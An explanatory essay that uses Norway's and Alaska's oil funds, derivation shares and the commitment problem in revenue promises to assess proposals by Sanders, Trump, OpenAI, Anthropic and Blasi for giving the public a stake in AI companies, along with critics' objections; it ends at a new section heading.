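# Oil funds and revenue-sharing rules as models for sharing AI windfalls

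## What resource revenues are and why promises to share them are hard to keep

Resource revenue is the money a government receives from oil, gas and mineral extraction on its territory. Extractive industries supply over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries and over 20% in mining countries, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012). Governments often promise part of this money to others. Norway has promised to save for future generations, Alaska pays cash to its residents, Nigeria owes a share to its oil-producing states, and Iraq has owed oil money to its Kurdistan Region and to Kuwait, which it had invaded.

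AI has revived interest in these arrangements because a few companies may produce an AI windfall, meaning very large profits or tax receipts beyond what normal business would yield. Another reason is that President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders are both open to the public owning part of those companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Sanders wants a public fund to hold a half stake in the biggest ones and has pointed to Norway and Alaska as precedents. The blogger Cameron disputes this comparison in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

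### Rent, and how a state collects it

The part of resource income worth promising to anyone is the resource rent, which is what remains from selling a natural resource after all production costs, including a normal return on capital. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $30 to find, pump and ship. That $30 includes the profit investors would have made by putting their money into an ordinary business. The other $40 is rent. The company would have produced the barrel without it, so a government can in principle take most of the $40 and still get the oil out of the ground.

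Rent changes by a much larger percentage than the price does. If costs stay at $30 and the price falls from $70 to $50, the rent halves from $40 to $20. If the price instead rises from $70 to $150, a little more than double, the rent triples to $120.

States collect rent through royalties, taxes and ownership, usually in combination. A royalty is a charge on production. At 10% it takes $7 from the $70 barrel, whatever the barrel cost to produce. This makes it easy to check, but it can exceed the rent. At a price of $32, the royalty would be $3.20 and the rent only $2, so the company might leave the oil in the ground. Taxes on profit adjust to costs. The IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries, FARI* lists ordinary corporate income tax among them, and sometimes an additional tax on rents or windfalls. A 50% rent tax on the $33 that remains after the royalty would bring in another $16.50,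 giving the state $23.50 of the $40 rent. But the tax office has to know the company's true costs, which the company has an incentive to overstate.

The state can own shares in the producing company, or it can keep ownership of the oil itself. In the production-sharing systems common in petroleum, the state keeps the oil and the company works as a contractor, taking enough barrels to cover its costs and splitting the rest with the state. A 60-40 split in the state's favour would give it $24 of the rent on our barrel.

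A country where this income far exceeds all other income may become a rentier state, funded mainly by resource rents rather than by taxes on its citizens. The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, government or chances of peace. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's primer *The Resource Curse* (2015) attributes these problems to features that set oil and minerals apart from other wealth, including the size of the rents, price swings, the industry's secrecy, the finite supply, and the large costs that come before any income.

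Those early costs make promises harder to keep. Suppose $20 of the $30 went on drilling the well and $10 covers running it. Before drilling, the company must expect to get at least $30 back. Once the well exists, the company will keep pumping for anything above $10, so the government could raise its take from $40 to nearly $60 and lose no oil from that well. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the government no longer needs to offer the terms that attracted the investor.

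### The commitment problem

A government that promises to share revenue usually has to enforce the promise itself. It controls the treasury and can often change the law. This creates a commitment problem, which means it is hard to make a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

A little algebra shows what such a promise depends on. Call the government's yearly resource revenue R and the share it owes s, so that it owes sR a year. If it stops paying, it gains sR at once. From the next year on it bears some loss, because voters punish it, say, or a producing region blocks a pipeline. It also goes on keeping the money it used to pay, which softens the loss. Let V be its yearly loss after default, net of what it goes on saving. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives next year compared with this one. A loss of V next year then counts as δV today, the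 same loss a year later counts as δ²V, and the endless series adds up to δV/(1−δ). The government keeps its promise while

sR ≤ δV/(1−δ).

If sR is $10 billion and δ is 0.9, then δ/(1−δ) is 9 and V must be at least 10/9, or about $1.11 billion. A fairly small yearly penalty is enough because a patient government counts many years of it. If a government expects to lose office soon and so has a δ of 0.5, V must be at least $10 billion.

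If R triples for a single year, the government owes 30 and will pay only if V is at least 3.33. A government with a V of 2 would pay in an ordinary year, when it would gain 10 by defaulting but lose 18, and default in the boom year, when it would gain 30 and still lose 18.

A permanent tripling of the amount owed makes the promise even harder to keep. V is the yearly damage from default minus the payment the government saves, so if V is 2 when the government owes 10, default does 12 of damage a year. If the government then owes 30 every year and the damage stays at 12, default leaves it 18 better off in every later year. The government would keep its promise only if default did at least 33.33 of damage a year, up from 11.11 when it owed 10.

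All this assumes that the penalty for breaking the promise does not grow with the windfall. If both triple, the promise is exactly as safe as it was. How the penalty changes as revenue rises depends on politics and can't be derived from the algebra.

Thomas and Worrall (1990) worked out a fuller version of this condition for foreign companies and host governments in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. No outside court can make the host pay more than it is willing to, so a contract lasts only if the long-run benefits of keeping it exceed the short-run gain from seizing the output. When output is high, seizing it is more tempting, so the contract has to offer the government more in later years. The best contract in their model therefore starts with low investment and delays payments to the host, which gives the host a reason to keep the contract. The model also assumes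 that there is no known final year, because the host would certainly confiscate the output in that year, and a company that foresaw this would never invest. This assumption is harder to meet for oil, which does run out, though nobody knows the date and a savings fund can last longer than the wells.

A penalty can also stop deterring a government once it has been imposed. Thomas and Worrall recount that the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the fuel distribution facilities of American companies. Sri Lanka, which then had no more aid to lose, went on to nationalise nearly all the others.

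There is some evidence that governments are more likely to break promises when windfalls are larger. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied the years 1960 to 2006 and found that governments are more likely to nationalise oil companies when prices are high and political institutions are weak. In an earlier version, which they summarised for VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs. Nationalisations nearly stopped in the 1980s and 1990s and returned with high prices in the 2000s. The same country is also more likely to expropriate in periods when its checks on the executive are weaker.

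A government that seizes an oil company loses a more efficient operator, which it could keep by raising taxes in good years instead. Guriev and his co-authors argue that governments still seize companies because a tax schedule tied to the oil price is itself a promise, and nobody outside the government can enforce it. Governments with strong institutions also rewrite their tax terms. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain changed its basic North Sea tax rate several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

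Most of the cases fall in one decade, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from a worldwide fashion for nationalisation. Comparing each country with itself does not solve this, because the fashion reached many countries at once. The return of nationalisation in the 2000s gives the price explanation some support. Promises to foreign companies also differ from promises to citizens and regions. A foreign company can withhold its next investment but has no vote, and seizing its assets may be popular. Citizens and regions have votes, and sometimes courts or control of territory, but they usually have no investment to withdraw. The mechanism is therefore safer to apply to revenue sharing than the numbers are.

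Contract design can make such promises easier to keep. Another column on VoxEU, about oil-price risk and investment treaties, argues that a government that cannot commit should receive payments that rise and fall with the oil price, since receiving more in good years makes it less tempted to seize the rest. A simple percentage share owed to citizens or regions does not reduce the temptation in this way, because the amount the government could keep by breaking its promise grows in proportion to revenue. A fixed sum would be easier to honour than a percentage when revenue is high, but harder when it is low.

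Ways to make promises binding seem worth having. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which more possibilities for commitment led to better outcomes for the group, even when some players had more of them than others. But a government can often rewrite the rules that bind it, which the players in the experiment could not do.

### Four devices

Norway puts its oil money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund often built from resource revenue. It limits withdrawals with a fiscal rule, which is a standing limit on what a government may spend, borrow or withdraw from a fund. If a fund holds 1,000 and the limit is 4% a year, the government may spend 40 that year and must leave the rest invested. Many of the people who stand to benefit are too young to vote or not yet born, so they cannot punish a government that overspends. The penalty has to come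 from somewhere else, perhaps from voters who value the rule or from parties that distrust each other's spending.

Alaska pays every eligible resident an equal cash dividend from a public fund. Adult recipients can vote and remember what they received last year, and a cut takes money from households across the state. That should make V large. It also gives candidates a reason to promise larger payments than the fund can sustain.

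Nigeria's constitution guarantees oil-producing states a share of revenue under derivation, the principle that a region receives a set share of the revenue from resources produced there. A constitutional share is slow to repeal openly, and it gives the states grounds to sue. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contrasts derivation with formulas that divide money by indicators such as population or need. Derivation may encourage faster extraction. Indicator formulas aim to even out differences between regions, but they can become very complicated, and producing regions may reject them.

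Iraq has set the Kurdistan Region's share in each year's national budget. This suits a country where people still disagree about how many people live where and who controls the oil, because legislators can revise the share as those disputes develop. But the promise lasts only a year, so the region has to bargain again for the next one. Legislators can default without repealing a law, by passing a budget with a smaller share or by passing no budget at all.

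### Three tests of survival

A device's survival depends on whether the rule is still in law, the government pays the money as the rule requires, and the share has kept its value. A country can meet some of these conditions but not others.

The legal test is the easiest to apply and probably the easiest to pass, since a rule can remain law for decades while ministers ignore it. The payment test compares what recipients got, and when, with what the rule's formula yields. For a spending limit, which is a promise to leave money unspent, it compares the actual withdrawal with the permitted one.

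The value test detects less obvious losses. Suppose a region is entitled to 10% of oil revenue and receives 10 when revenue is 100. If the government starts deducting 40 for other purposes before applying the percentage, the region receives 6. Its payment has fallen by two-fifths, even though the legal share is still 10% and the money arrives on time. Inflation also reduces the value of a dividend fixed in money terms. If prices rise 5% a year, the dividend loses half its purchasing power in about fourteen years.

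V makes this kind of erosion tempting. People notice when a legislature repeals a law but may not notice a new deduction, so a government can keep part of what it owes and incur little of the penalty. The loss is even harder to see when the windfall is growing. If revenue triples and a region's payment doubles, the region is richer than before, but its share of the total has fallen by a third. The value test therefore needs two figures, the payment's purchasing power and its share of all resource revenue.

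## The case for sharing AI gains through public funds and dividends

Five American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the public a financial stake in AI companies. They come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Senator Bernie Sanders; President Trump; and Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University. Some are much less detailed than others. Sanders has written a 38-page bill, while Trump has mostly talked to reporters.

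About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

### Why supporters want a public stake

Supporters argue that AI gets its value from the public's work. Companies train their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people wrote. In the opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders therefore calls AI a public resource and concludes that the public should share in the wealth from it.

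In a Bloomberg column, the tax attorney Andrew Leahey compares AI training with oil extraction. He thinks society has a larger claim on Google's Gemini models than on Windows, which Microsoft did not write using the collected works of Stephen King and code from millions of other people's projects. He would tax AI companies as Alaska taxes oil production and put the money in a national fund. The tax would fall on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Leahey expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but the rates he suggests would raise far less. At a millionth of a cent per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. Raising $10 million from it would take a thousandth of a cent per parameter.

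A higher rate would fix that, but a larger problem is that the argument from common knowledge supports a public claim without establishing its size. The companies also supplied engineers, chips and a lot of capital, and Sanders does not derive his 50% figure from the value of the training data. The argument also does not justify limiting payments to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the text.

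As machines do more of the work, more income goes to their owners, so Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* treats wider ownership as the way to keep the gap between rich and poor from growing. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) adds that governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and the tax rates are 25% on wages and 15% on capital income. The government collects 15 plus 6, or 21. If AI moves 20 from workers to owners, it collects 10 plus 9, or 19, just as more people need help. If the economy also doubled in size, the government would collect 38, which is more than before but a smaller share of the economy.

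A higher tax on capital would address the same problem, but the companies' political power gives supporters one reason to prefer a stake and to want it soon. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections gets in the way of talks with their executives, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company that earned ten times as much could spend more to fight a tax, and Congress can cut a tax in any year.

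Shares are harder to take back. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, so it can't pay the public less without also paying its other investors less. If it pays no dividend, the money stays in a business that the public partly owns. Shares also help when companies move profits to tax havens, because a shareholder owns part of the whole company wherever it reports its profits. AI could make such moves more common, and the tax specialist David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), wants reforms to stop them.

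Compound growth is the other reason to start early. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years but only about $1,280 in five. Anthropic uses this argument for giving Americans investment accounts before any disruption is visible, but concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

All of this protects the public better from the companies than from the government. Congress would still control the money from a public stake, so it would have a commitment problem of its own.

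### A pledge made before anyone has won

The idea of dividing the gains in advance predates these plans. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that AI companies pledge to give away a large part of any profits so big that only economically transformative AI could produce them. The companies would sign before any had a serious prospect of earning such profits. A company that does not expect to earn them gives up little by promising, and the public gets a claim on whichever company does.

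The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

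In 2019 that bill was distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of winning and, if it wins, would owe the same sum every year forever. They put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They use a 10% discount rate, but their figure matches multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times that donation. Both figures are small compared with what the winner would owe.

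The low expected cost also addresses a legal concern. Managers of an American company must act in its interests, and giving away $488 billion could seem to breach that duty. But courts judge such decisions by what managers knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the whole company at $100 million. Zuckerberg later gained more than $5.3 billion from them, which would have been absurdly high pay in 2005 if anyone had foreseen it.

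Signing the pledge has a low expected cost because a company is unlikely to win, but a company that has already won no longer has that reason to cooperate. It would gain $488 billion a year by escaping the pledge, and could spend a small part of that on lawyers and accountants. O'Keefe and colleagues hope careful drafting would close most loopholes, but they doubt that the Clause alone could stop a company that deliberately broke the pledge.

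They also accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They defend the pledge because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and because it could pay people in countries that could not tax the winning company. The pledge would best fit the argument from common knowledge, since all of humanity could benefit.

The cheapest time to ask the leading companies for a public stake has probably passed. OpenAI was worth $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so a 5% stake at that price would be worth $42.5 billion.

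### How the public would get its stake

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would donate part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI describes this and the paper's other ideas as early and exploratory.

OpenAI has reportedly offered to be the first company to donate equity to the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the proposed donation at between 1% and 5% of OpenAI's equity, after more than a year of discussions with White House officials. The donation would use no taxpayer money, but other shareholders would bear the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares to make a 5% gift, an investor with a 10% stake would end up with 9.5%. The talks were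 at an early stage on 2 July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since produced an agreement.

Sanders would impose a tax, paid in shares, on any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100. It would pay no cash, but an investor with 10 shares would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%.

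Under the U.S. Senate text, what Sanders calls a one-time tax could apply again. A company that later issued 10 shares to its employees, for example, would owe the fund another 10. Without that rule, the company could shrink the public's half by issuing shares to everyone else. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so that the tax fell only on those operations.

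The bill was introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Trump has not settled on a method. In June 2026 he said that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which suggests gifts. But his administration has so far acquired stakes mostly through deals with individual companies. Schena counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support similar deals with AI companies.

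Trump had also called for a national sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, says that no such fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. In Schena's view, the administration had made little progress on the idea by 31 July 2026.

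Blasi wants a national fund and separate state funds, and would let them borrow. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, an interview, he lists six ways to start a state fund: state treasury money; tax-free bonds; a tax on the AI industry's use of electricity, internet and real estate; gifts from billionaires; interest-free federal loans; and stock options that AI companies would issue each year, worth 1% of their equity. The funds would buy AI assets and repay their lenders from the returns.

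Borrowing could make a fund large quickly, but the public would bear any losses. A fund that borrowed $100 billion at 4% and earned 7% would keep $3 billion a year. If its investments fell by 30%, it would have $70 billion in assets and still owe $100 billion. Blasi said in the interview that neither Congress nor the state legislatures were giving such funds broad attention.

Anthropic has committed to the least. In an October 2025 post, it described national funds with stakes in AI as an idea for a fast-moving scenario with dramatic job losses, and warned that the ideas in the post did not necessarily represent its positions. In June 2026, it recommended starting immediately with individual investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It listed sovereign wealth funds among the options for a time when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but said it was not yet ready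 to advocate any of those options.

Sanders overstates Anthropic's support. His bill lists the company among industry leaders who back an AI fund, and credits it with proposing one to "distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". But Anthropic's post was describing someone else's idea, and it put those words in quotation marks.

### Who would vote the shares

Only Sanders answers this in detail. A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would cast all the fund's votes. The President would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

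The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any that carry extra votes. If all shareholders vote, half is enough to block a measure that needs a majority, but not enough to pass one alone. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if that hurt profits. Sanders wants this power as much as the money. He told reporters that the public needs to be able to say no to harmful AI developments, and that Altman's ideas did not go far enough.

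The two aims can conflict. Suppose the commission blocks a product that would have destroyed many jobs and earned $10 billion a year in profit. The fund would lose its half, $5 billion a year, or about $15 for each of 340 million residents. Most people might accept losing that much over one product, but blocking many would shrink the payments that make the fund popular.

OpenAI's reported offer would give the government too few shares to control the company. Blasi says he is not proposing nationalisation or public ownership, but he does not say who would vote the shares bought by his proposed funds. Trump has not explained who would vote either.

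### What each resident would receive

In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion in shares and that paying out 5% a year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That payout would total $350 billion, which does come to more than $1,000 per person. The payment depends heavily on the payout rate and the size of the stake.

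| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout rate | Yearly total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | 3% | $210 billion | $618 |
| The same shares after prices halve | $3.5 trillion | 3% | $105 billion | $309 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | 3% | $1.275 billion | $3.75 |
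| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | 3% | $255 million | $0.75 |

A 5% stake in one company is therefore mostly symbolic unless other companies follow or its value grows enormously. OpenAI would have to be worth $140 trillion, about 165 times its June 2026 value, for that stake alone to pay $618 a person at 3%.

The larger fund's problem is instead finding cash, because Sanders's bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Because the fund would own half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. If they paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

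Sanders also argues that if the companies lose value, they bear the loss, not the government. The government would lose no purchase money because it paid nothing for the shares, but residents' payments would still fall. He bases the payout on the fund's average month-end value over a single year. A percent-of-market-value draw would cushion payments against a crash for longer, because it withdraws a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over recent years.

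The bill does not guarantee residents a payment. It authorises Congress to appropriate the 5%, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it. Congress could divide the money however it liked among direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, and could spend none of it on direct payments.

Blasi would pay far fewer people at first and widen eligibility over time. Retirees whose jobs AI had affected would come first, followed by affected workers close to retirement, and then young children, who would get a starting sum to invest. He would exclude workers in the top 10% of incomes in each state and require recipients to do weekly service for non-profit groups.

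### What the plans take from Norway and Alaska

Sanders borrows Alaska's cash payment and, like Norway, ties spending to a percentage of the fund's value. But he leaves out how both places got their money. As DeHaven points out, those funds grew from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Washington doesn't own the AI companies, so it would have to take the shares, buy them or persuade someone to donate them.

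The oil funds also put oil money into other investments, which spreads the risk. Sanders's fund would begin with only AI shares, and his plan does not require it to diversify. A fall in AI share prices would then reduce the fund's value at the same time as the government's tax receipts from the industry. OpenAI's plan for a broader mix of investments is closer to the oil funds' approach, but the company has not proposed a firm rule on withdrawals.

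The Trump administration's existing stakes resemble neither model. Schena notes that any income goes back to the government and is not earmarked for any particular use. As a result, no group of citizens receives payments it would want to defend, and no rule requires the government to save any of the money.

Blasi's main model is Alaska's fund, but he would drop its equal payment to every eligible resident, at least in the early years. That would direct money to the people who most need it but give fewer voters a reason to protect the fund. He knows the danger, since he complains in the same interview that Alaska's politicians have taken money from the dividend to balance the budget.

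Anthropic's accounts would hold the money in each person's name, which should make it harder for a legislature to divert. But people could spend the money, and Congress would have to keep funding accounts for children born later.

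## The case against using oil funds as a model for AI

Critics of a public stake in AI include people who want much tighter regulation of AI companies and people who want the government to leave those companies alone. They raise three main objections. First, a government that owns shares in AI companies profits when regulation is weak. Second, Norway's fund may have worked only because Norway already had good government. Third, a government that relies on AI revenue may stop needing its citizens, which would leave it free to repeal whatever it had promised them.

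### Owning the companies it regulates

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote a book together about AI and democracy, share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but prefer other methods (*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, 2026). Once a government owns half of an AI company, any rule that cuts the company's profits also cuts the government's wealth. They expect such a government to relax regulation, hold back competitors and encourage the use of AI where it does not belong. If the value of the chip maker Nvidia rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a public stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

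They would tax the companies instead. But a tax on profits also gives the government a reason to want higher profits. At the 21% federal rate, the Treasury collects $21 from every extra $100 an AI company earns. If the government also owned half the company, as Senator Sanders proposes, its share of the remaining $79 would raise its total gain to $60.50, nearly three times as much. With the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered, the total would be $24.95, an increase of about a fifth.

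Taxing something other than profits replaces one conflict of interest with another. Sanders and Schneier favour Senator Elizabeth Warren's idea of taxing the energy that data centres use. Revenue from that tax would grow with every new data centre, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to approve more of them.

Sanders and Schneier want governments to influence how AI companies behave by building their own models, which the companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model from public universities. They rate it far above the leading commercial models for transparency and compliance with European law, but it can't compete with those models on performance. Until it can, it probably won't put much pressure on the companies.

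The critics' main evidence comes from Norway. Sanders and Schneier argue that its fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that dependence on oil has held back the government's own climate policy. The British magazine Prospect adds that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But Norway also taxes the industry heavily. It owns 67% of the energy company Equinor, according to People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that defends the senator's plan. It is hard to tell how much of Norway's reluctance on climate policy comes from owning shares and how much from taxes and jobs, so its record is a better argument against depending on an industry than against owning part of it.

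Prospect suspects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sees a 5% stake as a cheap way to protect the company against regulation. According to Cameron, Altman has reportedly rejected the idea in private. A stake that small would change the Treasury's finances too little to give the government much reason for leniency. If it did lead to leniency, that would probably be because it earned the goodwill of particular officials.

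Nolan warns in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that voters who expected money from AI companies would start to think like investors, and might mind less about lost jobs or unsafe products. Nolan points to union pension funds, which invest workers' savings in companies that weaken unions. The effect would depend on the size of the payment. If a fund paid $618 a person, a regulation that cut the payment by a tenth would cost each resident about $62 a year. That seems too little to turn people against a rule that protected their own jobs, but it could be enough to weaken support for rules whose benefits are less obvious.

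#### Can a better design remove the conflict?

People's Policy Project replies that the critics contradict each other. Some fear too little regulation, while R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* objects that the bill would give the government too much control over computing. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* predicts that companies that share the government as an owner would stop competing. People's Policy Project thinks the result depends on what officials want. Equinor makes large profits, while the US Postal Service breaks even or loses money because it has other purposes. Ownership also lets officials act without waiting years for a new law, as when President Trump used the government's special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois.

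The two complaints are compatible, though. A government could block safety rules that threaten its profits and still interfere in a company to reward its friends. The rescue of one steel plant is also weak evidence of what officials would do if a safety rule threatened hundreds of billions of dollars of public wealth. Officials also may not need shares to act quickly. People's Policy Project itself notes that Trump had Anthropic's Fable model shut down although the government owned no part of the company.

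Supporters can also make the government's shares non-voting. This would address the complaint about too much control, but not the one about weak regulation, because Congress and federal agencies would still write the rules for AI and the government would still gain from higher profits. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reject non-voting stakes because the public would get no say and a later administration could unwind a deal made by contract. They prefer the commission in the senator's bill, which has conflict-of-interest rules and is modeled on the Federal Reserve.

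A government that wants to keep its voting power will find it harder to spend the fund's money. Cameron points out that a government has to sell shares to turn their growth into cash, and loses influence when it does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a 50% stake is large enough to allow regular sales. But if the fund sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The senator's bill avoids this by barring payouts that require sales.

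Spreading the money across many industries does more to reduce the conflict. If a new regulation cut the value of AI companies by 20%, a fund that held only those companies would lose 20%, while a fund with a tenth of its money in them would lose 2%. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, finds that existing funds remain highly diversified across sectors despite the AI boom. But buying the whole American stock market would help less than it used to. According to Prospect, seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If all seven fell by 20%, a fund tracking the index would lose nearly 7%.

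The remaining defence is to keep politicians away from the fund. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gives Canada's public pension fund as the clearest example. The fund manages more than C$700 billion, and a board of experts appoints its managers and decides how to invest. The federal government can't change the fund's governing law without broad agreement from the provinces. An American fund would lack that protection if Congress created it by ordinary law, because Congress could amend the law in the same way. Independent managers would also do little about the conflict over regulation, because the politicians who write the rules for AI would still know how much the fund stood to lose.

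### Good government came before the fund

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905. It had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts, and news media that scrutinized the government. *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway* (Holden, 2013) describes how the country then managed its petroleum revenue. Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, finds it hard to assess how far other countries could copy this, especially those at a different stage of political and economic development.

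It is hard to tell whether spending rules cause countries to save more. Suppose ten well-run countries adopt a spending rule and ten badly run countries do not. The first group will probably save more even if the rule does nothing, because careful governments are more likely both to adopt rules and to save. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) find that the resource curse appears in countries with bad institutions but not in those with good ones, which fits Holden's account.

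*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* examined another part of Norway's system, the separation of the national oil company, ministry and regulator. The study looked at whether ten countries should do the same, and found that the separation worked where countries had both capable institutions and real political competition. Some people are more pessimistic. Stevens joked at an event reported by Norad, Norway's development agency, that the only way to repeat Norway's experience is to start with 4.5 million Norwegians.

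A column on VoxEU notes that Finland and Iceland had about half the incomes of Denmark and Sweden around 1900 and have since caught up without oil. But *Can Norway Be a Role Model for Natural Resource Abundant Countries?* points out that Norway was poorer than Denmark and Sweden from the 1950s to the 1970s, caught up as its oil industry grew, and took off in the 1990s. A well-run country can evidently get rich without oil, and oil can make it richer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of Norway's savings fund.

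The United States has many of the strengths that Holden lists, including long-established courts and a free press. But Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, thinks a national AI fund would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, and sees little of them in Washington. The federal government also runs a deficit, and a government that puts $100 into a fund while borrowing an extra $100 has saved nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list borrowing against the fund among its advantages.

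America has already tried to build a large public fund. According to Hoover's essay, the Social Security Act of 1935 planned a large reserve from payroll taxes to help pay future pensions. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that investing the reserve in companies would give Washington too much power, and many New Deal supporters also disliked political control of so much money. Congress limited the reserve to special Treasury securities. Within four years, it had largely abandoned the reserve and moved towards paying pensions from current taxes.

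Social Security pensions survived even though the savings plan did not. Nolan thinks they are hard to cut because people believe they have paid for them and deserve them. This gives some support to Alaska's approach of making payments that people come to expect, and less to Norway's approach of leaving money unspent.

#### Could a rule still help?

Supporters can reply that spending rules matter most for governments of middling quality. A government that owes $10 billion a year, and gives next year 0.9 times the weight of this one, keeps paying only if default would do at least $11.11 billion of damage a year. If the damage would be $15 billion, it pays even without a rule. If a rule adds $2 billion to the damage by making cheating easier to notice, a government that would otherwise face $10 billion of damage faces $12 billion and keeps its promise, while one that would otherwise face $5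 billion still defaults.

The design of a rule can matter even in a country with good institutions. The Economic Research Forum's *Fiscal management of oil resources in booms and busts* (2018) draws on Norway's experience to warn that a rule that is too lax over the price cycle can make booms and busts worse.

Countries outside Scandinavia have also succeeded with natural resources. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) contrasts the success of Norway and Botswana with the experience of Nigeria and Venezuela. Botswana's success suggests that the joke about Norwegians is too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that a spending rule was responsible. Testing that would require comparing countries with and without rules whose institutions are of similar quality.

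### The intelligence curse

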